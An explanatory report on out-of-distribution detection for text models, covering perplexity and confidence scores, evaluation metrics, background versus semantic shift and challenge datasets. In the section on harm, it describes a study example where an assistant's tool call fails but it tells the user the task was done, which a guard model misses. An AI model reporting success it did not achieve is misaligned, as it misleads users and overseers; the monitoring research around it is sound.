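# Why out-of-distribution detection for language models is hard: subtle shifts, repetitive phrases and skewed likelihoods

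## What an out-of-distribution detector for text does

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs unlike those a machine-learning system was built for. For a system that reads text, such an input might be a news story from an unfamiliar publisher, a request in another language, or a question on a topic missing from the training examples. When a detector flags such an input, the system can decline to answer, hand the text to a person or gather more information first. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the name to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016).

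In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) took PEGASUS, a language model for writing summaries, and trained it further on XSum, a collection of BBC news articles with short summaries. They then gave it articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. One was about a man in Kansas City who fled police, crashed his car into a bridge and swam in a creek in his underwear. The model's summary was "All images are copyrighted", which Ren and colleagues report as a common failure on CNN articles.

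The line may come from the way XSum was built. XSum uses the first line of each BBC article as the summary, and *XL-Sum* (2021), which describes a later BBC collection, reports that in many articles the first line contains information about the page, such as the author or the date of the last change. A copyright notice would fit that pattern, but this explanation is a guess. The summary is fluent English, so a reader without the article would have little reason to suspect that the model had failed.

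An out-of-distribution detector computes an anomaly score for each text and flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold. In this report, a high score means "unlike normal text", though many papers use the opposite sign. Developers usually have no examples of the unusual inputs the detector will face, so they set the threshold using normal texts alone. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) sets it so that 95% of normal texts held back from training are not flagged. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), which studies monitors for chatbots, gives the stricter example of a threshold that only 1% of ordinary safe conversations exceed.

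### Out of which distribution?

The reference distribution is the kind of text a detector treats as normal. In practice, the detector uses a sample of it, either the training set or a batch of inputs from ordinary use. A text is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the reference distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one.

Whether a text is OOD depends on the training data it is compared with. A film review from the website IMDB is ID for a classifier trained to sort IMDB reviews into positive and negative, but OOD for one trained on Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) uses each of these datasets in turn as ID and the other as OOD. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran, Baran and colleagues, 2023)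 does the same with newsgroup posts on computers, politics and sports, with one topic at a time as ID.

The definition is also very broad. For a classifier of cats and dogs, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) counts foxes and houses as OOD, as well as any dog breed missing from the training pictures. The houses are usually called "far OOD", while inputs close to the training data are called "near OOD" and are much harder to detect.

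The natural reference for a small classifier is its training set. That choice is awkward for a large language model, because developers first train it on a large part of the public web (pretraining) and only afterwards on smaller, selected sets (post-training, or fine-tuning when it serves one task). *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between ID and OOD as blurry for this reason. Benchmark text can also appear in pretraining data. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found summaries from the XSum benchmark in C4, a cleaned crawl of English web pages that developers use for pretraining.

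A researcher who wants text that is certainly new to a model can control everything the model trains on. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does so with a small model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no typing errors, so misspelt words are almost guaranteed to be new to the model. Nobody can do this with a model trained on the web, so Feng and colleagues start from ordinary pretrained models, train their monitors on a set that leaves out certain kinds of misbehaviour, and test on the missing kinds. They concede that those kinds may well occur in the pretraining data, but they argue that models acquire most of their safety behaviour in post-training, so a gap at that stage is the one that matters. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, disregards pretraining and counts a text as OOD if it differs from the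 reference sample for the deployment.

The last definition is the practical one for a working system, because an operator can collect a sample of normal traffic but usually can't search the pretraining data. However, under this definition, a harmless topic that is missing from the sample also counts as OOD.

Papers also differ in how they define OOD text. Arora and colleagues define it by origin, so a text is OOD if it did not come from the reference distribution. Hofmann and colleagues define it by probability, so a text is OOD if its probability under the reference distribution falls below some small value. The two definitions usually agree, but a very unusual article that the BBC did publish is ID by origin and OOD by probability, and a bland article from a rival publisher could be the reverse. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues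 (2025) reserve the term "anomaly detection" for the search for inputs that differ markedly from the rest, and point out that such inputs need not indicate a change of distribution. This report defines ID and OOD by origin, but a score based on probability can only track the definition based on probability, and this mismatch causes some of the failures described in later sections.

### Perplexity, confidence and distance

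A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next one. The chain rule of probability turns these predictions into a probability for a whole text of n tokens:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability in context, −ln p, in units called nats. A certain token has surprisal 0, and the rarer the token, the higher the value. Here is a five-token sentence with made-up probabilities:

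| Token | Probability given the tokens before it | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| driver | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| fled | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| from | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| police | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The five probabilities multiply to 0.00001, and the surprisals add up to 11.51, which is −ln 0.00001 (the rounded figures in the table come to a hair more). The average is 2.30 nats per token. Perplexity is the exponential of that average:

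perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ) = exp(2.30) ≈ 10

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick among ten equally likely tokens at each step. Perplexity averages over tokens because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which makes long texts improbable simply for being long. At a perplexity of 10, a single token has a probability of 0.1, while a ten-token text has a probability of only 0.0000000001. Arora and colleagues also tried the raw probability as a score and found it highly sensitive to length.

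The formula that Arora and colleagues call perplexity in that paper omits the minus sign, so it gives the reciprocal of perplexity, which is 0.1 for the sentence above. Their detector still works correctly because it flags a text as OOD when the score falls below the threshold, and a low value in their formula means high perplexity.

Papers also differ on which text they score. Arora and colleagues fine-tune GPT-2, a small language model, on ID text and compute the perplexity of the input. Ren and colleagues compute the perplexity of the model's summary, given the article. In the example of the man in the creek, Arora's method would score the long, peculiar story, while Ren's scores only the four-word summary about copyright. A model may give those four words a high probability no matter how badly they fit the story.

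A second family of scores needs a classifier. The classifier's last step, the softmax, turns its raw outputs into probabilities for the possible labels y, and the confidence score, or maximum softmax probability (MSP), is the largest of them:

confidence(x) = maxₖ p(y = k | x)

If a classifier rates a review as 97% positive and 3% negative, its confidence is 0.97. Detectors treat low confidence as a sign of out-of-distribution text. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this as a simple baseline, and Li and colleagues, who are critical of the approach, still judge it highly competitive.

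Other detectors look inside the model. As a network processes a text it represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and Ren and colleagues average the vectors of the final layer to get one vector z for the whole text. From reference texts they compute the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction and how those variations go together. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then

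D²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The inverse matrix in the middle makes distance count for less in directions where normal texts vary a lot. Suppose that reference vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates, with a standard deviation of 10 in the first and 1 in the second. A text 10 units from the mean along the first coordinate gets D² = 1. A text 5 units from the mean along the second gets D² = 25, so it is much more unusual even though it is closer. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proposed a score of this form for neural classifiers, using the distance to the nearest class mean. A summariser has no classes, so Ren and colleagues fit one mean to the articles and another to the summaries.

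Li and colleagues object that scores built on a classifier don't measure whether an input comes from another distribution. Confidence scores reflect how sure the classifier is about which known label to assign, and distance scores reflect whether the internal features are unusual. In their example, a classifier of cats and dogs confidently labels an aeroplane because the aeroplane happens to share some feature that tells cats from dogs. Similarly, a classifier of restaurant reviews might confidently label an angry letter to a bank "negative". The objection means that such scores can't be guaranteed to work, but only measurement can show how often they work anyway.

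### Reading AUROC and FPR95

Suppose a detector uses perplexity as its anomaly score, and a tester runs it on twenty ID texts and twenty OOD texts. To keep the counting simple, only five different scores occur:

| Anomaly score | ID texts | OOD texts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 15 | 7 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 3 |
| 35 | 0 | 6 |
| 50 | 1 | 8 |

The most common summary is the AUROC, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of OOD texts caught against the share of ID texts wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. The area under it is the probability that a random OOD text gets a higher anomaly score than a random ID text, with ties counting half. The table gives 20 × 20 = 400 such pairs. The OOD text scores higher in 327 of them and ties in 42, so the AUROC is (327 + 21) / 400 = 87%. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and random scores give 50%.

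Only the order of the scores matters. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%, which is far too high for images that contain no digits. But its confidence on real digits was usually higher, so the AUROC was still 90%.

Swapping the two columns of the table, so that the OOD texts get the low scores, lowers the AUROC to 13%, far below the 50% expected by chance. The two groups are as separable as before, but the detector now flags normal texts first and lets the OOD ones through. Reversing the score would restore the AUROC to 87%. However, as Saghir notes, somebody needs labelled OOD examples to know that the score should be reversed, and a detector fitted to normal text alone comes without them. The case that opened this section shows a mild reversal. Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of 42.4% for perplexity on the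 CNN and Daily Mail articles, which means that summaries of these unfamiliar articles tended to score as slightly more normal than summaries of BBC ones.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, whereas a deployed detector uses one. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is measured at a single threshold, but papers differ on which class is positive. Hofmann and colleagues choose the threshold that lets 95% of ID texts pass and report the share of OOD texts that also pass. In the table, that threshold lies between 25 and 35, where 19 of the 20 ID texts and 6 of the 20 OOD texts pass, giving an FPR95 of 30%. Arora and colleagues choose the threshold that catches 95% of OOD texts and report the share of ID texts wrongly flagged. For the same detector and texts, that threshold lies between 8 and 15 and flags 12 ID texts, giving an FPR95 of 60%. Lee and colleagues report the complement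 of the first figure, the share of OOD inputs caught when 95% of ID inputs pass, which here would be 70%.

None of these measures depends on how rare OOD texts are, but their rarity matters a great deal in use. If the threshold is 30 and 100 of 100,000 incoming texts are OOD, then at the rates in the table the detector catches 70 of them and also flags about 5,000 normal texts. Only about one flag in seventy is correct. This is why a limit on the false alarm rate, such as 1%, is appealing, even though the detector then catches fewer OOD texts.

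### Unfamiliar text, mistakes and harm

Hendrycks and Gimpel distinguished predicting whether a classifier will get an example wrong from predicting whether the example comes from a different distribution. The two often go together, which is why low confidence can serve for both, but a classifier can also be just as accurate on a new distribution as on the one it was trained on. One classifier that Arora and colleagues trained on sentences from film reviews was 93.8% accurate on such sentences and 94.4% accurate on Yelp reviews. A detector that flagged every Yelp review would have identified the out-of-distribution examples perfectly but caught no more mistakes than random flags would. Confidence barely distinguished the two kinds of review (AUROC 57.5%), as one would expect of a classifier that handles both equally well.

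In the work on summaries, the two problems call for different scores. Ren and colleagues had people rate 100 summaries from each of four collections and measured how well each score predicted the ratings, using Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. On BBC articles, perplexity predicted the ratings somewhat (0.256), while a refined version of the Mahalanobis distance barely did (0.053). On chat dialogues, which are far from the training data, the distance did better, with 0.314 against 0.068 for perplexity. Over all four collections, a simple combination of the two did better than either alone, with 0.415. This combination ranked the summary of the man in the creek among the three worst from its collection, so a system that used it to decide when to withhold a summary would have withheld that one early.

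Detecting unfamiliar text is also different from detecting harm. A guard model is a classifier trained on examples of safe and unsafe conversations. Feng and colleagues describe the question it is meant to answer as "is this safe?", and the question for an OOD detector as "is this something I've seen before?" In one of their examples, an assistant tries to add "buy groceries" to a to-do list. The software returns an error, but the assistant tells the user that the task is on the list. The guard model passes the conversation because such calls had always succeeded in its training data and were labelled "safe". The OOD detector flags it because the error message is new.

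That detector does not test for deceit, though, and would have flagged an honest report of the same error just as readily. To measure how often detectors flag harmless text, Feng and colleagues include 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili, which are OOD. Their test data also include 784 unsafe conversations of the same kind as the training set, which an OOD detector has no reason to flag because they are in-distribution. Some experiments deliberately treat harmful text as OOD. Saghir uses non-toxic messages as the reference and toxic messages as the OOD class, so the AUROC measures whether harmful messages also happen to be unusual.

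## Changes of background and changes of meaning

A classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative can meet two kinds of unfamiliar text. A book review has "novel" and "chapter" where the training reviews had "film" and "scene", but its words of praise and complaint are much the same. A request for two cinema tickets shares plenty of vocabulary with film reviews, but neither label fits it. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* calls the move from films to books a background shift, because the features that change have nothing to do with the label. The ticket request is a semantic shift, because the features that determine the label change. (Papers on images usually call background shift "covariate shift".) Earlier work on text had mostly paired datasets arbitrarily, and the distinction gave a reason why perplexity and classifier confidence succeed on different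 pairs.

### Why confidence should miss a change of background

Arora and colleagues assume that a text x splits into semantic features s and background features b, which meet three conditions:

p(x) = p(s) · p(b)

p(b | y) = p(b)

p(s | y) ≠ p(s)

The two parts are independent of each other, the background is equally common under every label y, and the semantic features are not. In film reviews "beautifully" is semantic, because it occurs more often in positive ones, while "film" is background. Bayes' rule then gives the output of an ideal classifier:

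p(y | x) = p(s | y) · p(b | y) · p(y) / ( p(s) · p(b) ) = p(s | y) · p(y) / p(s) = p(y | s)

The background terms cancel, so confidence, which is the largest of these label probabilities, depends on the semantic features alone. Nothing cancels in the surprisal of the text:

−ln p(x) = −ln p(s) − ln p(b)

Suppose that half of all reviews are positive and that "beautifully" occurs in 8% of the positive ones and 2% of the negative ones, or 5% overall. "Film" occurs in 60% of both kinds and "book" in 1% of both. If a text is reduced to "beautifully" and "film", the classifier's confidence is 0.08 × 0.5 / 0.05 = 0.8, and the surprisal is −ln(0.05 × 0.6) = 3.5 nats. Replacing "film" with "book" leaves confidence at 0.8 but raises surprisal to 7.6 nats.

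Surprisal includes the semantic term too, so perplexity should also detect semantic shifts, but the background term varies among normal texts, which can hide a change in meaning. Suppose an unknown class adds 10 nats to the total surprisal of a text, and the totals for known and unknown classes each follow a bell curve. The AUROC is 92% if the standard deviation within each group is 5 nats, but only 64% if it is 20 nats.

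Arora and colleagues tested the argument on simulated data from Gaussian distributions. Probability worked better than confidence for detecting background shifts, while confidence worked better for large semantic shifts. Probability still worked poorly for small shifts, where the two distributions largely overlapped.

### Fourteen pairs of datasets

For the test on real text, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned two models on each ID dataset. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that researchers often turn into a classifier, supplied the confidence score, and GPT-2 supplied the perplexity. The team compared the two scores on 14 pairs of English datasets.

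Two of the pairs are semantic shifts, made by holding out classes. On HuffPost news, the classifier learned the five most frequent categories, and the other 36 served as OOD. Confidence reached an AUROC of 78.9% and perplexity 60.2%. On Wikipedia extracts, with four classes as ID and ten as OOD, confidence reached 88.8% and perplexity 75.4%.

Arora and colleagues also trained an oracle detector, a classifier trained on examples of the OOD data it would have to detect, as a rough upper limit. On the news pair, however, it reached only 72.0%, less than confidence scored without such examples. Overlapping categories may be part of the reason. Baran and colleagues, who later used a newer edition of the same collection, merged its 42 categories into 17 to avoid confusion between similar ones. Even then, confidence reached only 74.2% on the held-out categories, and the best of their eight detectors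 reached 80.1%.

The other twelve pairs are background shifts, which keep the task and change the source. Six of them use three sets of reviews, SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), IMDB and Yelp. The other six use three datasets for natural language inference, SNLI, MNLI and RTE, where a classifier decides whether the first of two sentences implies the second. The table orders the pairs by how much the classifier's accuracy changed on the new source.

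| ID → OOD | Change in accuracy (points) | Perplexity AUROC (%) | Confidence AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE → SNLI | +6.9 | 81.2 | 45.1 |
| RTE → MNLI | +2.2 | 81.4 | 55.5 |
| SST-2 → Yelp | +0.6 | 98.7 | 57.5 |
| IMDB → Yelp | −0.1 | 77.9 | 67.1 |
| SST-2 → IMDB | −1.8 | 97.9 | 66.2 |
| MNLI → SNLI | −4.4 | 75.7 | 56.1 |
| Yelp → IMDB | −5.0 | 86.6 | 61.8 |
| IMDB → SST-2 | −6.3 | 96.9 | 82.6 |
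| MNLI → RTE | −8.3 | 68.0 | 76.5 |
| Yelp → SST-2 | −9.3 | 98.9 | 85.9 |
| SNLI → MNLI | −12.2 | 96.7 | 75.6 |
| SNLI → RTE | −22.6 | 94.6 | 78.7 |

Perplexity did better on eleven of the twelve pairs. The exception is MNLI to RTE, where confidence scored 76.5% and perplexity 68.0%. MNLI draws its sentences from several genres, so a language model fine-tuned on it may assign higher likelihoods to text from a new source. Perplexity's next-lowest score is on the other pair with MNLI as ID, which fits that guess.

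Perplexity's highest scores probably partly reflect differences in format as well as topic. All four review pairs with SST-2 score above 96%, while the two between IMDB and Yelp score 77.9% and 86.6%. Baran and colleagues report an average of about 10 words per text for SST-2, compared with 231 for IMDB and 133 for Yelp.

Arora and colleagues also varied the size of each shift. To change the background, they added 25 to 200 words of unrelated text to SST-2 sentences, using Wikipedia articles for the ID copies and online comments for the OOD copies. Perplexity separated the two sets of copies better as the added text got longer. To change the meaning, they moved more and more news categories from ID to OOD, and detection based on the model's confidence improved.

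Larger models made the contrast less clear. On IMDB to Yelp, the larger classifier raised the score for confidence-based detection from 67.1% to 74.5%, close to the larger language model's 75.5%. The news figures hardly changed. Arora and colleagues speculate that the larger classifier picks up some background features, which an ideal classifier in their derivation would not use.

### When the classifier copes anyway

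The table suggests that some background shifts may not need a detector. The SST-2 classifier was 0.6 points more accurate on Yelp reviews than on its own kind of text, yet perplexity would flag nearly all of the reviews. Arora and colleagues suggest that domain adaptation, making a model work across sources, may be the better aim when mainly the background shifts.

Some work on images builds this view into the definition. *COOkeD* (2025) treats covariate-shifted inputs as ID because the classifier should handle them. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that counting them as OOD contradicts the goal that a model should generalise beyond its training data. Li, Lu and colleagues add that detecting new classes and generalising can conflict in training. When they trained an image classifier to be uncertain about a large set of outliers, detection of most new classes improved,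 but accuracy on covariate-shifted images fell by more than 10%.

The objection holds for Yelp but not for all twelve pairs. A classifier trained on SNLI lost 22.6 points on RTE, which Arora and colleagues also class as mainly a background shift. Part of that loss may come from the labels, because RTE has two and SNLI has three. An operator who receives unlabelled text from a new source can't tell in advance whether it will behave like Yelp or like RTE. Arora and colleagues therefore defend the cautious policy of flagging any shift in settings where mistakes can do serious harm, such as healthcare.

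Confidence helps somewhat to tell the two cases apart. Its AUROC was at least 75.6% in the five pairs where accuracy fell by more than 6 points, and at most 67.1% in the other seven. Twelve pairs built from six datasets are too few to establish a rule, but the split suggests that the background shifts confidence misses are mostly those that do little harm. Perplexity shows no such pattern. Its AUROC was 98.7% where accuracy rose slightly and 68.0% where accuracy fell by 8.3 points.

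### No winner in later benchmarks

Baran and colleagues later tested eight detectors, using three groups of newsgroup posts for semantic shift and the same three review datasets for background shift. Confidence scored between 89.8% and 95.7% on the newsgroups and between 75.7% and 91.6% on the reviews, so background shift was again harder for it. The ranking of the detectors also changed with the type of shift. GradNorm, a score based on the gradients in the classifier's last layer, scored 1.1 to 4.3 points higher than confidence on all six newsgroup pairs but lower on all six review pairs.

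Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues found a similar reversal in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023). Their detector measures how smoothly a network turns one layer's vectors into the next layer's. On SST-2 to Yelp, it did better than confidence with RoBERTa (62.7% against 54.3%) and with ELECTRA, another pretrained model (59.4% against 43.0%). On held-out newsgroup classes, it did worse than confidence with both models. They suspect that confidence did poorly on Yelp because the models classify Yelp reviews better than SST-2 sentences, which fits the pattern in the table.

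The absolute figures vary more between papers than the pattern does. For RoBERTa's confidence on the shift from SST-2 to Yelp, Arora and colleagues measured 57.5%, Jelenić and colleagues 54.3%, and Baran and colleagues 75.7%.

There is also evidence against the idea that confidence is suited to detecting new classes. Li, Lu and colleagues used BART, a language model, as a classifier trained on MNLI, and set the confidence threshold so that 95% of MNLI examples passed. More than 92% of QNLI examples also passed, close to the 95% that random scores would have let through, even though MNLI's labels don't fit QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. The result fits their objection that confidence reflects only how sure a classifier is about its known labels.

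*NLP-ADBench* (Li, Li et al., 2024), the widest of these comparisons, tests 19 methods on eight datasets. Sixteen combine one of eight general anomaly detectors with text vectors from either OpenAI or BERT, an older language model. The other three process the text directly. In each dataset, one class, such as "World" in a news collection or spam among text messages, serves as the anomaly, and the detectors train only on the rest.

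No method was best on every dataset. OpenAI's vectors combined with LUNAR, a detector that compares each text with its neighbours, came first on five datasets, with 92.3% on one news collection. On spam text messages this combination reached only 71.9%, while DATE, which learns to spot replaced words, reached 94.0%. The spam messages contain telltale strings such as phone numbers and "Urgent!", which suit a method that works token by token.

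All eight tests in *NLP-ADBench* use held-out classes, so they can't show how the methods handle background shift. The benchmark also includes neither perplexity nor classifier confidence. It does show that knowing the type of shift isn't enough to choose a detector. Negative reviews are the anomaly in both its film review and Yelp datasets, but LUNAR using OpenAI's vectors scored 64.7% on the film reviews and 94.5% on Yelp.

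### Background relative to which labels?

Those negative film reviews come from the same IMDB collection that Arora and colleagues use. A negative review is ID for their classifier, which is trained on both labels, but it is a semantic shift for a detector trained only on positive reviews. Likewise, moving from film reviews to book reviews is a background shift for a sentiment classifier but a semantic shift for a classifier that sorts reviews by product.

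Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, make this dependence exact. In their simplest case, each of k classes is a Gaussian cloud around a mean vector μ, and the semantic space contains the directions in which those means differ:

S = span{ μ₁ − μ₂, …, μₖ₋₁ − μₖ }

Every direction perpendicular to S is background. Under mild assumptions about training, a linear classifier provably ends up with no sensitivity to the background directions. If positive reviews centre on (2, 0) and negative ones on (−2, 0), only the first coordinate is semantic. New texts centred on (2, 50) are far from the positive reviews but get the same outputs.

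For non-linear classifiers they prove a weaker result, that sensitivity to a background feature shrinks as the training loss falls, but only within the range of values that the training data cover. A background that never occurred in training lies outside that range. The derivation by Arora and colleagues has the same gap, because p(b) is zero for such a background and can't be cancelled. A real classifier may therefore react to a new background, as the larger one perhaps did to Yelp.

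A set of k classes gives a semantic space of at most k − 1 dimensions, so a two-class sentiment classifier has one. Long and colleagues note that with very many classes, the semantic space may fill the whole input space and leave no background. A general-purpose language model has no fixed label set. If its "labels" are the tens of thousands of tokens it can predict next, almost any feature of a text helps determine one of them. The distinction between background and meaning becomes usable again when somebody adds a narrower task, such as sorting conversations into safe and unsafe, for which a change of language is background.

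The independence assumption is also weak, because the cancellation requires the two kinds of feature to be independent within each label, and the three stated conditions don't guarantee this. For example, a set of reviews might be half about films and half about cars, with the word "unpredictable" in half of each. Among film reviews, 90% of those with the word and 10% of those without it are positive. Among car reviews, the figures are 30% and 70%. All three conditions hold, because the product and the word are independent, half the reviews of each product are positive, and the word is somewhat more common in positive reviews overall. Yet a review containing "unpredictable" gets a confidence of 0.9 if it is about a film and 0.7 if it is about a car.

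Background and semantic features can't always be separated. The word "page-turner" both identifies a book and praises it. Real shifts are also mixed, since a held-out news category brings new vocabulary along with a new label. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) treats both semantic and covariate shift as matters of degree and sorts images accordingly. Detectors did best when the semantic shift was large and the covariate shift was small, so a change of background can interfere with detecting a change of meaning.

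Arora and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed two disjoint sets of features "for simplicity". They also acknowledge that failures on challenge data, which are test examples built to exploit a model's weaknesses, show the need for a better framework. Their account still explains why a classifier can be confident about text to which a language model assigns very low probability, and why detectors may rank differently on new sources than on new classes. It applies best to a classifier with a short, fixed list of labels.

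## Small shifts and what makes them small

Perplexity and confidence are both poor at detecting OOD text that differs from normal text by only a few words. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* attributes some of these failures to "small shifts", in which the normal and OOD distributions largely overlap. A shift can be small in at least three senses. It may change few words in each text. It may leave the two distributions overlapping so heavily that most texts could have come from either. Or it may barely change a particular detector's scores, however much it changes the texts.

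A shift can be small in one sense and large in another. If an editor replaces every article in a BBC sample with a different random BBC article, nearly every word changes but the distribution stays the same. If the editor instead adds the same invented word to the end of every article, each text changes by only one word, but the original and edited distributions no longer overlap. If 1% of the articles turn into gibberish with a perplexity of 10,000, the mean perplexity might jump from 20 to about 120, even though 99% of the articles are unchanged.

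### Challenge data and the oracle detector

The clearest examples come from challenge datasets, several of which concern natural language inference, where each pair of sentences has a premise and a hypothesis that may follow from it. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) examined 100 mistakes by a leading model on MNLI. They attributed 29% to how many words the two sentences shared and 13% to strong negations such as "not".

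They then built test sets around these weaknesses. For the Word Overlap set, they added "and true is true" to the hypothesis of every pair in the MNLI development set, and for the Negation set they added "and false is not true". Both additions are true in any circumstances, so the correct label stays the same. For the Spelling Errors set, they misspelt one random word, for example by swapping two neighbouring letters. (Naik and colleagues place the misspelling in the hypothesis, whereas Arora and colleagues place it in the premise.)

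These edits lowered the accuracy of the model that Naik and colleagues examined from 74.2% on the original pairs to 51.1% on Spelling Errors, 47.2% on Word Overlap and 39.5% on Negation, where guessing among the three labels gives 33%. The edits did not make the pairs much harder for people, whose labels on a sample of the Word Overlap pairs matched the official ones 91% of the time.

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid people to reverse the sentiment of IMDB film reviews while keeping them coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One editor changed the "worst" scene in a sports film to the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. A small neural classifier trained on original reviews was 79.3% accurate on other originals but only 55.7% on edited ones, where BERT did better.

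Arora and colleagues treated each of these sets as OOD and the ordinary MNLI pairs or IMDB reviews as ID. They compared perplexity and confidence with their oracle detector, a logistic regression on word counts trained on 80% of the test data and tested on the rest.

| OOD set | Perplexity AUROC (%) | Confidence AUROC (%) | Oracle AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 44.5 | 60.5 | 99.9 |
| Word Overlap | 42.4 | 61.7 | 99.8 |
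| Spelling Errors | 43.9 | 57.7 | 98.4 |
| Counterfactual reviews | 53.5 | 63.7 | 77.5 |

(Perplexity also scored below 30% on three sets with much repetition, Length Mismatch, Antonym and Numerical Reasoning, but 98.3% on HANS, a set built from templates.)

The oracle's success on Negation is no surprise, because every OOD pair contains the words "false" and "true". Perplexity responds so weakly because it averages over the whole text. Adding k tokens with an average surprisal of b to the end of a text of n tokens with an average of a changes the overall average by

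k · (b − a) / (n + k)

In an invented example, a pair has 30 tokens averaging 3.0 nats and the five added tokens average 2.6, so the overall average falls by 0.06 nats. If normal pairs differ from each other with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, the AUROC is about 45%, close to the measured figure for Negation. The measured figure also supports the direction of the change. The ID set contains MNLI pairs without the phrase and the OOD set contains the same pairs with it, so an AUROC below 50% means that the phrase tended to make the pairs look slightly more normal.

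The figures for misspellings are harder to explain. A misspelling should make a text less probable, yet perplexity scored below 50%. A detector based on word counts also recognised nearly all the misspelt pairs, which is odd because many of them must contain errors missing from its training examples. Both results would make sense if the files differed in some other way, such as formatting, but this is a guess.

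### A limit set by the overlap

The total variation distance measures how much two distributions overlap. If P is the distribution of ID texts and Q that of OOD texts, it is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of texts E:

δ = max over E of | Q(E) − P(E) |

The total variation distance δ is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For the Negation set, let E contain every pair whose hypothesis ends in "and false is not true". Then Q(E) is 1 and P(E) is practically 0, so δ is close to 1.

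The distance limits every possible detector. At any threshold, the texts that a detector flags form a set like E. The share t of OOD texts that it catches can therefore exceed the share f of ID texts that it wrongly flags by at most δ:

t ≤ min( f + δ, 1 )

The AUROC is the area under the curve of t against f, inside a square with sides of length 1. The inequality keeps the curve out of a triangle in the top left corner, whose two shorter sides both have length 1 − δ. The area of that triangle is (1 − δ)²/2, so

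AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)²/2

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proved this bound, in the equivalent form 1/2 + δ − δ²/2, to study how well any detector can tell AI-written from human-written text. The bound holds for any two distributions. If δ is 0.1, the AUROC can't exceed 1 − 0.81/2 = 59.5%, however good the language model behind the detector. The best detector for a particular pair of distributions may fall short of the bound, but its AUROC is at least (1 + δ)/2, here 55%, because a detector can reach that value by flagging exactly the set E where the two distributions differ most.

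The bound also works backwards. A measured AUROC gives a minimum for the distance:

δ ≥ 1 − √( 2 · (1 − AUROC) )

The oracle's 99.9% on Negation implies a δ of at least about 0.955, and its 99.8% on Word Overlap implies at least 0.94. The appended phrase is a small edit, but it causes a large shift, and the distributions hardly overlap. Arora and colleagues' explanation for perplexity's failure on these two sets therefore can't be right if it refers to the texts themselves rather than to their perplexity scores, which do overlap.

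*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) supports this view with evidence from classifiers. Further training on a small number of Word Overlap or Negation examples restored a model's accuracy on those sets, but the same treatment did not significantly improve accuracy on Spelling Errors. At least for the appended phrases, both the classifier and the detector fail because they lack examples.

A change of source can also produce texts that differ clearly but that perplexity separates poorly. Arora and colleagues also used single MNLI genres as ID and OOD. With articles from the online magazine *Slate* as ID and fiction as OOD, perplexity reached only 60.6%, while the oracle reached 94.2%, which implies a δ of at least 0.66. When they swapped the roles, perplexity reached 81.6%. The total variation distance is the same in both directions, so the 21-point difference must come from the language models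 and their scores. *Slate* articles may be more varied than fiction, in which case a model trained on *Slate* would give fiction a lower perplexity than a model trained on fiction would give *Slate*.

*Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) gives a more recent example, from work on AI-written text. A classifier could separate human and AI text almost perfectly, even with single sentences, if its training data matched the test data. Pangram, a commercial detector, was nearly perfect on older language models but labelled only 34% of the texts from the newly released GPT 5.4 as fully or partly AI-written. The human and AI texts still differed greatly, but the existing detector no longer separated them.

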